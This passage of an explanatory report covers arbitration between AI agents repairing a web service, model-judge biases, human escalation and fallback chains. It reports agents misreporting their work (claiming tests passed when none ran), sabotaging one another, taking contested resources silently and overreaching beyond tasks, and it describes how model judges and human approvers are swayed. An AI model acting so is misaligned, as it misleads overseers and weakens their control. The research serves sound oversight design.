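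| Fixed procedure | No agreement after 10 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| First average only | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the trial where the fixed procedure failed to converge, the resilience agent would not switch from charging the batteries to discharging them. It cut its flexibility setting from 0.3 to 0.02 (on a scale from 0 to 1), and the program imposed the last average it had computed. The limit on rounds guaranteed a result, so the trial did not end in deadlock.

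All three methods produced similar average settings, with little diesel power and a modest discharge from the batteries. Negotiation came closest to outcomes that neither agent could improve without harming the other, but its results varied most from trial to trial. Poudel and colleagues conclude that more structure makes the results steadier and fairer. They judge fairness trial by trial, which matters because an agent that loses badly in one trial and wins easily in the next looks fairly treated on average. In the average scores, though, mediation has the largest gap between the two agents, at 0.12 compared with 0.07 for each of the other methods.

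The test was narrow, with only two agents and one hour of simulated data, and the mediating model did not clearly outperform a short program. The contested commands were also all numbers, so a program could fall back on their average, which it can't do with commands such as a restart and a rollback. The researchers intend their framework for other kinds of decisions too, but they didn't test any.

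### Which of two instructions a model follows

An arbiter's input contains conflicting text. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) measured how language models respond to such text in *Position, Role or Label?*. Their benchmark, WhoWins, has 1,080 scenarios with up to five instructions that no reply can satisfy together, such as naming the same data field in different styles. They changed the order of the instructions but not the wording, and a program checked which instruction each reply followed. They tested 14 open-weight models (models anyone can download) and scored almost 1.9 million replies.

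The first of two contradictory lines won 72% to 95% of the time, depending on the model, when both were in one message, but only 23% to 63% of the time when each had its own message. If models treat proposals the same way, the release agent's restart could win simply because the software listed it first, and could lose if the software sent each proposal separately.

A later command may also override the operators' policy. Software usually puts the policy in the system message, a part of the input reserved for the operator's instructions. When the policy came first and a later line contradicted it, the Qwen 3 models followed the policy 6% to 17% of the time, the Qwen 3.5 models 12% to 42%, and the two gpt-oss models 63% and 76%. OpenAI, which developed the gpt-oss models, had trained them to give system messages priority. Numbering the instructions by priority helped, especially when the models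 reasoned before replying, but even with only two priority levels, no model followed the order in as many as 95% of usable replies. A keyword search found that at most 3% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions mentioned the conflict or hedged.

*Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) studied conflicts between two sources of equal rank. An agent received a stored note about its user and a file of company procedures that contradicted the note. In one scenario, the agent's task is to start a software deployment. The note says that the user deploys to an old server address, but the file requires a new one. Three open-weight models completed 1,383 runs on 52 such scenarios. The agent followed the company procedure between 28% and 97% of the time, depending on the model and the type of conflict, so there was no stable order of precedence. In 89% of the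 runs, the agent said nothing about the conflict. When it acted by calling a tool, it almost never wrote any text.

Pandey also added a sentence giving company procedures absolute precedence over the user's notes. The sentence raised compliance in the two stronger models, though they still broke the rule in up to 17% of runs for some types of conflict. GPT-OSS-20B had usually refused to take an irreversible action that the user's note forbade, following the procedure in only 28% of such conflicts. With the new sentence, it followed the procedure in 90%. An operator who writes "the availability agent takes precedence" to settle routine conflicts could similarly weaken a prohibition meant to have no exceptions.

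The two studies found different effects of order. In WhoWins, the first line in a message had the advantage. In Pandey's runs, placing the procedure later, nearer the task, helped it in all six combinations of model and conflict that involved facts or working methods, but not in conflicts over the format of a reply. WhoWins used single lines, while Pandey used labelled blocks of text. Operators therefore can't correct for order by assuming that the first or last proposal has the advantage, and have to test their own arbiter on the kind of input it receives.

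Applying either study's results to arbitration is an inference, because the models tested were carrying out instructions themselves, whereas an arbiter compares other agents' proposals. Both studies also used short, artificial conflicts and only open-weight models.

### Persuading a model judge

Research on language models as judges is closer to arbitration, since a judge compares two texts and picks one. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) gave the same bias tests to seven language-model judges and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. When the two answers swapped places, the five judges released in 2026 hardly changed their verdicts, but all eight decision models changed theirs. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone also cut a typical decision model's accuracy from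 99% to 42%. Operators might still be tempted to use a decision model as an arbiter, because it costs a small fraction of what a 2026 language-model judge does.

The order of presentation had a much larger effect in harder cases. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 court cases on which the appeal judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for each side, and 20 judge set-ups (mostly pairs of settings for the same or closely related models) decided between them. Reversing the order of the parties changed 11% to 58% of the verdicts, depending on the set-up, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most stable.

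The newer judges may be better, but the difficulty of the cases probably matters too. In most of Lukassen and colleagues' comparisons, one answer was known to be better, and the decision models mainly changed verdicts that had been low-confidence. The three repairs are more like the court cases, because competent agents disagree about them.

An arbiter's bias toward the first or second option also depends on the model. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far a judge's choices depart from an even split between the two positions. The departure was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro but 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from the same family. Operators who switch to a cheaper arbiter would have to repeat their tests.

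Suttle and Lillis mainly studied whether a stronger advocate wins more often. They assigned the advocates to the two sides at random, so each should have won half the time if the arguments made no difference. The stronger advocate won 58% to 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate won between 63% and over 90% of the time against the weakest. In the web service, the repair could therefore depend on which agent runs on the most persuasive model.

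Some persuasion is desirable because an arbiter should respond to relevant facts. Giving an advocate the arguments from the real case made it slightly more successful, which suggests that content played a part. A judge that resists persuasion may still be a poor one. The smallest GPT-5 model, with minimal reasoning, seemed the least persuadable, but it also changed 58% of its verdicts when the parties swapped places. It probably couldn't tell a strong argument from a weak one.

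Giving the arbiter only one side's argument is riskier. In a further test, the judges first decided a case without arguments and then received an argument for the opposite result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11% of cases when given only the argument, but in 55% when also shown its earlier decision, with the argument presented as a reply. The other Claude set-ups showed the same pattern, while several other models showed the reverse. An arbiter that orders a switch could therefore reverse a sound decision simply because the release agent appealed. The arbiter should treat an appeal as a new case, with all three proposals and without its earlier ruling.

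Letting the agents argue for longer doesn't reliably help. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defend a true and a false statement about science or technology before a weaker judge. After the debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be due to chance. Adding more model judges didn't significantly improve the results. In panels made up of one kind of model, a minority that started out right switched to the majority's answer more often than a minority that started out wrong, while the reverse happened in mixed panels.

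Persuasive wording can also sway a judge without adding any argument about the merits. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) reports that language-model judges gave mathematical solutions higher scores when the solutions contained persuasive language, although the mathematics was no better. Even GPT-4o, the most resistant model in that test, raised its scores by up to 4.2%. An agent that habitually writes confident reports would have an advantage over one that lists its doubts, even without intending to manipulate the judge.

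### Making the rulings more reliable

Shuffling the proposals stops one agent from always having the better position, but a single ruling may still depend on the shuffle. It is safer to ask for several rulings in different orders. With three proposals, three orders are enough to put each repair once in every position:

1. switch, restart, roll back
2. restart, roll back, switch
3. roll back, switch, restart

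An arbiter that always picks the first proposal would name three different repairs, and the program that collects the rulings could then record that there is no decision.

A verdict that changes when the order of the options is swapped is less likely to be correct. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges agreed with the reference answer on 60% to 69% of the pairs where swapping made no difference, but on only 47% to 51% of the pairs where it did. The stable verdicts were still wrong in roughly a third of cases. But on a set of tricky comparisons with one clearly better answer, *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that position swapping lowered accuracy by 4 to 13 percentage points because it discarded correct verdicts. For the web service, each discarded verdict would mean more delay or the default action.

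A model can also give different rulings on the same question. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each, with the order shuffled. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the model's own majority. It took 11 repetitions to match the majority of all 50 with 95% probability, and 15 for the least stable questions. The study covers only 29 questions and the models are older, so a newer arbiter may need fewer repetitions.

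Three rulings per question would have been enough if every question had been equally unstable, since the majority-of-three formula gives an error of about 5% when *p* is 13.6%. More were needed because the instability was concentrated in a few close cases. When 40% of individual rulings go against the majority, even a vote among 11 rulings picks the minority's answer a quarter of the time. Operators then learn more from how close the vote was than from which answer won. Repeating the ruling also doesn't correct a bias that affects every ruling, and different models tend to make the same judging errors.

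The arbiter has to make any repeated rulings before the repair starts. If it reconsiders once a minute during a 20-minute rollback, and each new ruling has a 13.6% chance of choosing a different action, the rollback has about a 5% chance (0.864²⁰) of surviving all 20 rulings. As with repeated votes, the remedy for this livelock is to keep the ruling until the repair has finished or failed, unless a separate safety check stops the repair.

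Having each agent fill in a form limits how it can persuade the model. The form could cover the repair, its expected duration, how to undo it and the supporting evidence, while the monitoring system supplies the error rate. It should leave out the agents' names and any claim that others agree. Several of Lukassen and colleagues' decision models favoured an answer when the prompt claimed that most people preferred it or that a famous model had written it. All proposals should also share the same layout, because in *Judging the Judges*, four of five model judges chose the version with headings, lists and similar formatting 73% to 97% of the time, while people chose it 57% of the time.

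A form with only fixed fields would defeat the purpose of the arbiter, though, because agents could not report facts that nobody foresaw. A free-text field lets them report such facts, but it also restores some of their ability to persuade the arbiter. An agent could also write "the policy requires a restart" there, and the arbiter might take it for an instruction. Operators can reduce the risk by requiring agents to cite, for each claim, a log entry that a program can look up.

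The arbiter should also return one name from a fixed list, and the system should take its default action if it can't read the reply. Suttle and Lillis discarded 0.15% of their trials because the judge named no clear winner, and they noticed that a verdict occasionally contradicted the reasoning above it. In *Judging the Judges*, asking for the reasoning first reduced the preference for formatting but didn't remove it. A test that forces an immediate answer can greatly exaggerate the order effect in an arbiter that explains itself before deciding. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) examined 924 pairs on which a judge did not open its reply with a verdict. When they forced an immediate verdict, swapping the answers changed it for 90% of the pairs, compared with 47% when the judge wrote its reply first.

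Logged explanations help people find out afterwards why the arbiter chose a repair, and the agents' silence in Pandey's runs is a good reason to require them. But a sound explanation doesn't prove that the decision was sound. *Tampered ML* (2026) had models compare an original research design with a copy that contained a planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 often chose the original in one order but not in the other. In 92% of these cases, its explanation for the correct choice had identified the flaw. An engineer who read only that explanation would have no reason to suspect an order effect. The log should therefore also record the exact input, the order of the proposals and the model version, so that someone can rerun the case with the order reversed.

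## Passing the conflict to a person

When a vote ends in a tie, or a language-model arbiter returns "no decision", the system can ask a person, which engineers call escalation. A person may have information that the agents lack and can be held responsible for the result, but people are slow and sometimes don't reply. Operators therefore need rules for what the system does while it waits and what it does if no reply comes.

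### An escalation, step by step

Suppose the web service fails at noon and the agents' votes for the three repairs tie. The arbiter then works through a procedure like this one:

1. It checks whether to ask. The operators have told it to do so when its rule gives no winner, when the winning command can't be undone, or when the same conflict has come back three times in an hour.
2. It holds back the three repairs and every other command that would change the installed version or move traffic. Monitoring continues. If a rollback were already running, the arbiter would let it finish its current step, so that no server is left with a mix of files.
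3. It sends a request to the engineer on call. The request lists the three repairs, how long each should take, how to undo each, the error rate that the monitoring system has measured, and what will happen if nobody answers.
4. It accepts an answer only from engineers on a list, through a login that no agent holds. Otherwise an agent could approve its own repair, or a stranger could, much as a person who owned neither agent set off the long exchange in *Agents of Chaos*.
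5. After five minutes without an answer, it asks a second engineer. After ten, it takes the default action.
6. It records the decision, closes the request and lifts the hold.

A system can also pass the conflict to a person after a set number of refusals. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a mode in which an automated check reviews each command in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), once the agent has had three commands blocked in a row or twenty in a session, the program treats it as unable to make progress and goes back to asking the user.

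### What the freeze costs

Holding everything until a person answers is harmless when an agent wants to buy office chairs, but during an outage it prolongs the disruption for customers. A successful restart takes one minute, a switch two and a rollback 20. If the engineer answers after ten minutes, the total times become 11, 12 and 30 minutes. If nobody answers and the default is to change nothing, the outage continues indefinitely.

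The arbiter can avoid most of this by holding only the commands that are hard to undo and running one that is easy to undo in the meantime. Here, switching traffic to the standby site gives customers a working service after two minutes, and the engineer can then choose between a restart and a rollback at the main site without keeping customers waiting. The operators can send the traffic back later, but they first have to copy over any orders that the standby site has taken.

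This default action gives the availability agent its first choice every time, so the operators have introduced a small fixed ranking. They also need another default for when the standby site is down or an intruder may be in it. The restart and the rollback both have drawbacks, so it is better to choose between them in advance than to leave the choice to whatever the software does when a timer runs out.

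How long the arbiter should wait for an engineer depends on how much harm a wrong repair does. Suppose the default repair is wrong 30% of the time, the engineer's choice is wrong 10% of the time, and a wrong repair adds 20 minutes to the outage. Asking the engineer then saves (0.3 − 0.1) × 20 = 4 minutes on average, so it isn't worth keeping the service down for more than four minutes while waiting. If a wrong repair destroys records that take 48 hours to restore, the same calculation gives a limit of 9.6 hours. A single time limit for all conflicts will therefore be far too long for some and far too short for others.

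### One person's queue

An engineer who settles a conflict in five minutes on average can handle 12 an hour. If conflicts arrive at random and the handling times vary at random too, the mean time from request to decision, in minutes, is

60 / (12 − *c*)

where *c* is the number of conflicts per hour.

| Conflicts per hour | Share of time the engineer is busy | Mean time to a decision | Decisions that take over 10 minutes |
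|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes | 37% |
| 10 | 83% | 30 minutes | 72% |
| 11 | 92% | 1 hour | 85% |
| 12 | 100% | Grows without limit | Eventually almost all |

At 6 conflicts an hour, the engineer is idle half the time, but a decision takes on average twice as long as the work itself because requests that arrive while the engineer is busy have to wait. Going from no conflicts to 10 an hour adds 25 minutes to the mean decision time, and going from 10 to 11 adds another 30. At 12 an hour, the engineer has no spare time to catch up after a busy spell.

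The last column assumes that the engineer works through every request in order, including those past the ten-minute limit. Dropping expired requests shortens the queue, but each of them then gets the default action. At 10 conflicts an hour, most conflicts could end in the default action, even though the scheme appears to be under human control.

The formula also underestimates waiting times, because real conflicts come in bursts. If one faulty release causes ten conflicts at once, the last one waits about 50 minutes, even if the rest of the day is quiet.

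Reading each conflict carefully makes the queue longer. If 8 conflicts arrive an hour and the engineer spends five minutes on each, the mean time to a decision is 15 minutes. At seven minutes each, it rises to 105 minutes. When the backlog grows, the engineer can do little to reduce it except spend less time reading each conflict.

### When nobody answers

If only one engineer is allowed to decide, that engineer is a single point of failure. If the engineer is unreachable 10% of the time, one conflict in ten goes without a decision, even if the operators run spare copies of the agents and the arbiter.

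An unanswered request does more harm when the agent that sent it is holding a lock. Suppose the security agent has taken the deployment lock for a rollback. It reaches a step that would delete recent customer records, asks for permission and keeps the lock while it waits. The availability agent needs the same lock for its switch, and the release agent's restart has to wait too, so all three agents are stopped until someone answers the request.

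If the engineer has to answer on a web page that runs on the failing service, the result is a deadlock. The engineer can't answer until the service works, the service won't work until an agent repairs it, and the agents can't act until the engineer answers.

The remedy is for the agent either to release its locks before asking a person, or to hold them under a lease that ends when the request ends. Another agent may then start working on the service in the state the first one left it, so agents should ask only between steps, when the service is in a safe state.

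A late answer to an expired request can do harm. Say the arbiter switches to the standby site at 12:10 because nobody has replied, and the security agent then starts a rollback at the main site. At 12:25 the engineer finds the noon request and taps "restart". Restarting made sense at noon, but it would now interrupt the rollback. Each request therefore needs a number, like the fencing tokens that stop stale commands, so that the arbiter can reject an answer to a closed request and show the engineer the current state.

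A second contact helps when the first is unreachable or overloaded. If two engineers are each unreachable 10% of the time, and their absences are independent, both are unreachable only 1% of the time. If they share the queue, the mean time to a decision at 10 conflicts an hour falls from 30 minutes to about six. But their absences are unlikely to be independent if they sleep in the same time zone or rely on the same paging service. Each may also assume that the other is dealing with the request. The first valid answer should close the request, because otherwise the engineers can give opposite orders and create a new conflict for the arbiter to settle.

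### How closely people look

All of this assumes that the person who answers has thought about the question. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people have to approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions without checking them, can occur on the first request of the day. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that it affects both experts and beginners, and that training and instructions don't prevent it.

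Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of its requests for permission. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so that figure alone proves little. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one request partway through each session was replaced by a plainly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

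Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, and the testers had no work at stake. Engineers guarding their own company's service would probably refuse more. But the decline over a session fits what users report. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed 107 software practitioners about agents' requests. Of these, 47.7% said that they read the requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People seldom overstate their own carelessness, so the true figures may be worse.

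Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't show what the command would do. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it also approves every command in the script.

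People approve actions they never asked for even when the request is clear. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading the user's bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling. Participants who were asked about every action approved 40.3% of these. Another group first wrote standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for four kinds of action, and approved 66.8% of the out-of-scope actions they were then asked about. People who had chosen "never" for a kind of action weren't asked about it, so the second figure may come from more permissive people. Even so, the group with rules blocked fewer out-of-scope actions overall.

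Escalating a conflict has an advantage over requesting permission because the engineer has to choose a repair and can't just answer "yes". Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its individual requests, which suggests that people think harder about a whole course of action than about one step. The operators would lose this advantage if the arbiter marked one repair as recommended and put a button next to it, because the engineer could then approve that repair without considering the others.

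### Judging from the agents' own accounts

An engineer paged at night will decide from what the arbiter's request contains, and the easiest thing to include is each agent's own summary. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such summaries with logs of the agents' actions in a collection of 5,851 coding sessions. A typical session had 59 actions and a final report with four claims. On average, the report referred to about one action in eleven, and a language model that read only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the log.

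Those figures aren't alarming in themselves, since any summary leaves things out. But when an agent had departed from its plan, its report tended to match the plan more closely than the work it had done. Some agents also reported that all tests had passed when the log contained no test run. A security agent that abandoned a rollback halfway could similarly write a report that makes the rollback look complete.

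People can miss an agent's errors even when they are shown every step it took. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, the screen listed the agent's steps along with summaries, and people still missed small errors that mattered. Ten of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes ended with a wrong answer. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before. Each study had only 12 people, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

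Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had more success in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. Their 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about an agent's requests, and half of the requests broke the user's instructions. In one example, the agent asks to send a file to an approved auditor. The request looks harmless, but several steps earlier the agent built the file from raw data that the user had said not to send. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

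| What the request showed | Forbidden requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact command as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the earlier steps linked to their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

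Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The further gain from linking them could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 20 points fewer forbidden approvals to 4 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests with either the log or the linked display.

For the web service, the request should state effects as well as commands. An engineer learns less from "roll back" than from "roll back to a version that can't read the records customers have created since 11:40". The facts should come from the logs and the monitoring system, as they did in Hossain and colleagues' design, which ignores the agent's account. This adds another component that can fail. In a separate test, their monitor detected 89.2% of the violations, so a reviewer would have received no warning of the other 10.8%.

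The engineer also has to weigh the agents' arguments against each other. Carro and colleagues, whose debates did little to help most model judges, also ran five experiments with 507 people. They chose little-known topics in science and technology and balanced the groups so that about half the participants started with a false belief. Reading a debate between two AI models raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser arguing for one answer didn't help (51.3% before, 48.8% after). In an earlier experiment, reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges were 70.1% accurate on factual claims after a debate.

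An engineer on call knows the service far better than those participants knew their topics, but has less time and must choose among three repairs. The results support showing the engineer all the agents' arguments side by side rather than letting the fastest agent brief the engineer alone. But they give no reason to expect that a person who reads three well-written arguments will usually choose the right repair. Carro and colleagues got their best human result, 65.3%, by combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, which few companies can arrange during an outage.

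### When agents ask for help themselves

The arbiter would have fewer conflicts to detect if agents stopped and asked a person whenever they met one, and they sometimes do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines why Claude Code stops on its own. The most common reason, in 35% of cases, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. In 11%, it stopped to get approval before acting. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. The reasons for stopping were also classified by another copy of Claude.

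Agents are less reliable at asking for help when the conflict is with other agents. Some agents in Anthropic's migration experiment called a truce and asked for a person, but often only after sabotaging one another. In Xie and colleagues' tests, some agents that took over a contested resource never mentioned doing so. The arbiter should therefore trigger the handoff to a person, with an agent's own request for help as an additional trigger.

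As users gain experience, they approve less and interrupt more. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Over a similar span, the share of the agent's turns that users interrupt rises from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic reads this as a move to active monitoring. That can work when a developer is watching the screen, but not when a repair agent runs at night with nobody watching.

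### Which conflicts are worth a person's time

People review requests worst when there are many and nearly all are harmless. The evidence on approvals is therefore a strong argument against asking a person about everything, but a much weaker one against asking rarely.

Some conflicts do need a person. The engineer may know that an electrician is about to cut the power at the standby site, which isn't recorded in any of the agents' logs. If a rollback destroys customers' records, somebody also has to explain the decision to those customers and have the power to change the rules afterwards. But this need for accountability doesn't justify involving the engineer if they approved the rollback in 16 seconds as the fortieth request of the night, because the operators then have someone to name in the report but no more control than before.

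The case for passing a conflict to a person is strongest when nobody can undo the action, because even hours of waiting may do less harm than a mistake. Such actions also seem rare. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If the same share held for an arbiter that settles 1,000 conflicts an hour, it would send a person eight an hour, and the mean time to a decision would be 15 minutes. The share may well be higher among repairs to a live service. Anthropic is moving its users to automated checks but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

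Somebody still has to sort the actions correctly. Yan also tested a language model that classified software tools by their consequences, and a rule forbidding one kind of action would have missed 14% of the tools of that kind. Operators who limit agents to a short list of named operations can mark each one by hand. They should avoid marking everything "ask", because that postpones the decision until the service is down and the engineer has a queue. Yan's participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules.

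Batching, or putting several conflicts into one request, reduces interruptions but helps only if the conflicts are related. Suppose 10 conflicts arrive each hour and are sent in pairs. If both conflicts in a pair come from the same faulty release, the engineer may settle them in six minutes, and the mean time to a decision falls from 30 minutes to 12, plus the time spent waiting for the second conflict to arrive. If the two are unrelated and take ten minutes together, the mean rises to an hour. The arbiter should group conflicts by the release or server involved and send urgent ones immediately.

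## Combining schemes and planning for their failure

A conflict stays unresolved when a vote ends in a tie, an arbiter crashes or the engineer on call doesn't answer. Operators can prepare for this by chaining schemes, so that when one reaches no decision, the next takes over. The chain usually ends with a scheme that always produces an answer, even if it is a crude one.

### Four stages in a smart home

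*S5-SHB Agent* describes a chain for a home in which several AI agents can control the same device. When two of them send it different commands, the system works through four stages:

1. If one command comes from the safety agent, which deals with fire, gas and smoke, that command wins.
2. Otherwise, a language model chooses between the commands.
3. If the language model fails, a program scores each agent on its past performance, and the higher score wins.
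4. If scoring fails too, the agent with the higher fixed priority wins.

The score in the third stage is

*S* = 0.6 × *a* × (1 − 0.5*c*) + 0.4*p*

where *a* is the share of the agent's past commands that the system accepted, *c* is the agent's conflict rate and *p* is its fixed priority, from 0.4 for maintenance to 1 for safety.

In this example, the language model is down, the climate agent sends a command to turn the heating on, and the energy agent sends one to turn it off. The priorities below come from the system, and the other figures are invented.

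| Agent | Accepted | Conflict rate | Priority | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | 95% | 10% | 0.5 | 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74 |
| Energy | 90% | 40% | 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.67 |

The heating goes on. The fixed ranking in the fourth stage would have turned it off, so the temperature of the house depends on which stages are working. The formula also lowers an agent's score for being in conflicts, even when the agent was right, so an agent that often objects to bad commands loses influence.

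The developers tested the system in a simulated home, with agents running on four of Google's Gemini models. They confirmed that residents' preference settings can't change the safety agent's priority, timed how quickly the system recorded commands, and introduced faults such as a gas leak. In ten sessions the system accepted all 3,916 of the agents' decisions. Acceptance seems to mean only that a command passed the system's own checks of things like signatures and permissions, so it doesn't show the decisions were right.

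*S5-SHB Agent* also claims that the arbitration resolved every conflict. But its experiments don't measure how many conflicts each stage settled, or test whether the scoring takes over when the language model is disabled. The first stage can also fail, because its safety agent is a language model. If the agent mistakes steam for smoke, its command overrides the others and no later stage checks it.

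### Detected and undetected failures

A later stage starts only when an earlier one fails in a way the system can detect, such as a crash, a missed deadline or an unreadable reply. If a stage returns a wrong command on time and in the right format, the system carries it out and no later stage runs.

Suppose the first arbiter gives no answer in 1% of conflicts and a wrong answer in another 1%, and the fallback gives no answer in 1% of the conflicts it receives. Out of 100,000 conflicts, 1,000 go to the fallback and 10 remain unanswered, so the unanswered share falls from 1% to 0.01%. A second fallback would answer nearly all of those 10, but it wouldn't correct the first arbiter's 1,000 wrong answers, because only unanswered conflicts reach a fallback. The first fallback also makes mistakes, and if 10% of its answers are wrong, it adds another 99 wrong answers.

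An independent check before execution can turn some wrong answers into detected failures. Suppose the check rejects 90% of the wrong answers and, by mistake, 2% of the right ones. Wrong answers from the first arbiter then fall from 1% to 0.1% of all conflicts. But the fallback, which already received 1% of conflicts, now also receives the 0.9% where the check rejected a wrong answer and the 1.96% where it rejected a right one. This nearly quadruples the fallback's share to 3.86%, so it has to be good enough for regular use.

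Researchers have tested such a check in mobile networks. Under the Open RAN design, different companies can supply control applications for the same base stations, and these applications often conflict. One may lower a transmitter's power to save energy while another raises it to improve coverage. *xTRUCE* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) places an arbiter between the base stations and the applications, which may run on language models. The applications can request targets, such as a minimum data rate, but can't command the equipment. The arbiter never relaxes the physical limits or the operator's rules. If the targets don't all fit within them, it gives priority to the most important class. For example, if the capacity is 100 and the targets are 70 for the first class and 50 for the second, the first class gets 70 and the second gets 30.

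The arbiter's calculation can take too long, so it has a chain of fallbacks:

- a standby action that it has already verified, if the network's configuration was due for review
- the previous action, if a new check shows that it is still within the limits
- a conservative baseline action

All of these satisfy the same hard limits, so a late calculation may reduce performance but doesn't remove the protection. Xia and colleagues report that, on a radio testbed, a safe action was ready in every 100-millisecond interval, even when badly wrong proposals made the main calculation overrun. Their guarantee assumes that a safe baseline always exists and that the limits describe the network correctly. The first assumption is reasonable for a base station, but a failing web service may have no safe action to fall back on.

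### Undoing a wrong repair

Some wrong answers will pass any check, so operators should prefer repairs they can undo. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) sorts repair actions by how a system can recover from them. The system can simply repeat some actions. Others, such as adding three servers, have an exact inverse. A third type needs a remedy written in advance. For example, a step that takes traffic off a server has to come with one that restores it. The system blocks irreversible actions unless an operator authorises them.

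*UndoBench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents recover from interrupted work, classes switching between two copies of a service as an action that needs such a remedy, and paging someone as irreversible. Undoing also gets harder when agents share a system. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) points out that cancelling one agent's work must not undo another's. For example, if the security agent has patched the standby site since the availability agent moved customers there, moving them back must leave the patch in place.

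Someone also has to notice when a repair needs undoing. In *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark in which agents maintain a running service, 44 of the ReAct agent's 46 actions targeted faults that were still present at the end. An arbiter that recorded those actions as successful repairs would almost always have been wrong.

Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues (2026), in *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN*, measured how much monitoring can help when an arbiter keeps issuing decisions but their quality falls. Their arbiter blends two applications' requests for transmitter power. It tries 21 blends on a simulated copy of the network, called a digital twin, and applies the one that scores best on data rate and energy use. When the researchers gave the twin a figure for the power of neighbouring transmitters that was wrong by 10 decibels, the arbiter's choices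 scored an average of 11.19 points below the best possible, although it never missed a decision.

In the monitored version, the arbiter compares the predicted score with the observed one after every action and updates a running average of the error:

new average = 0.7 × old average + 0.3 × latest error

Once the average reaches 1, the arbiter returns to the best action it has already tried on the live network. This fallback reduced the shortfall from 11.19 points to 0.55. A constant error of 2 points triggers it in two steps (the average rises to 0.6, then 1.02), an error of 1.1 triggers it in seven, and an error of 0.9 never does.

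The test conditions favoured the method. The researchers chose the threshold on the same runs they used to evaluate it. The twin was accurate for the first ten steps, which gave the arbiter a good action to return to. The best action also stayed the same throughout each run. On a network where the best action changes, the remembered one could become a bad choice.

A web service needs repairs too rarely for a running average to be useful. Its arbiter could instead attach a prediction to each repair, such as "fewer than 1% of requests fail within two minutes", and treat a wrong prediction as a detected failure. *SHACR* (2026) describes a similar loop in a smart-home system, which scans the home for conflicts, asks the user to approve a repair, carries it out and scans again. If the conflict is still there, a language model proposes a different repair.

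### Waiting as a stage

Some conflicts end without any intervention, so a chain can include a stage that waits. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN*, simulated one for conflicts over transmitter power. Their program predicts the weakest signal any user will receive in the next half-second and compares it with a minimum of −95 dBm (a measure of signal strength on which values closer to zero are stronger). About 95% of its past predictions were within 3.36 decibels of the true value, which gives three ranges:

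- **−91.64 or above.** The signal should be strong enough even if the prediction is too high, so both applications' commands go ahead.
- **Below −98.36.** The signal will probably be too weak, so the program reduces or blocks the power cut.
- **In between.** The program holds back the power cut and checks again half a second later. After two such delays, it has to intervene.

If no permitted change protects the signal, the program takes a predefined safe action and logs the case.

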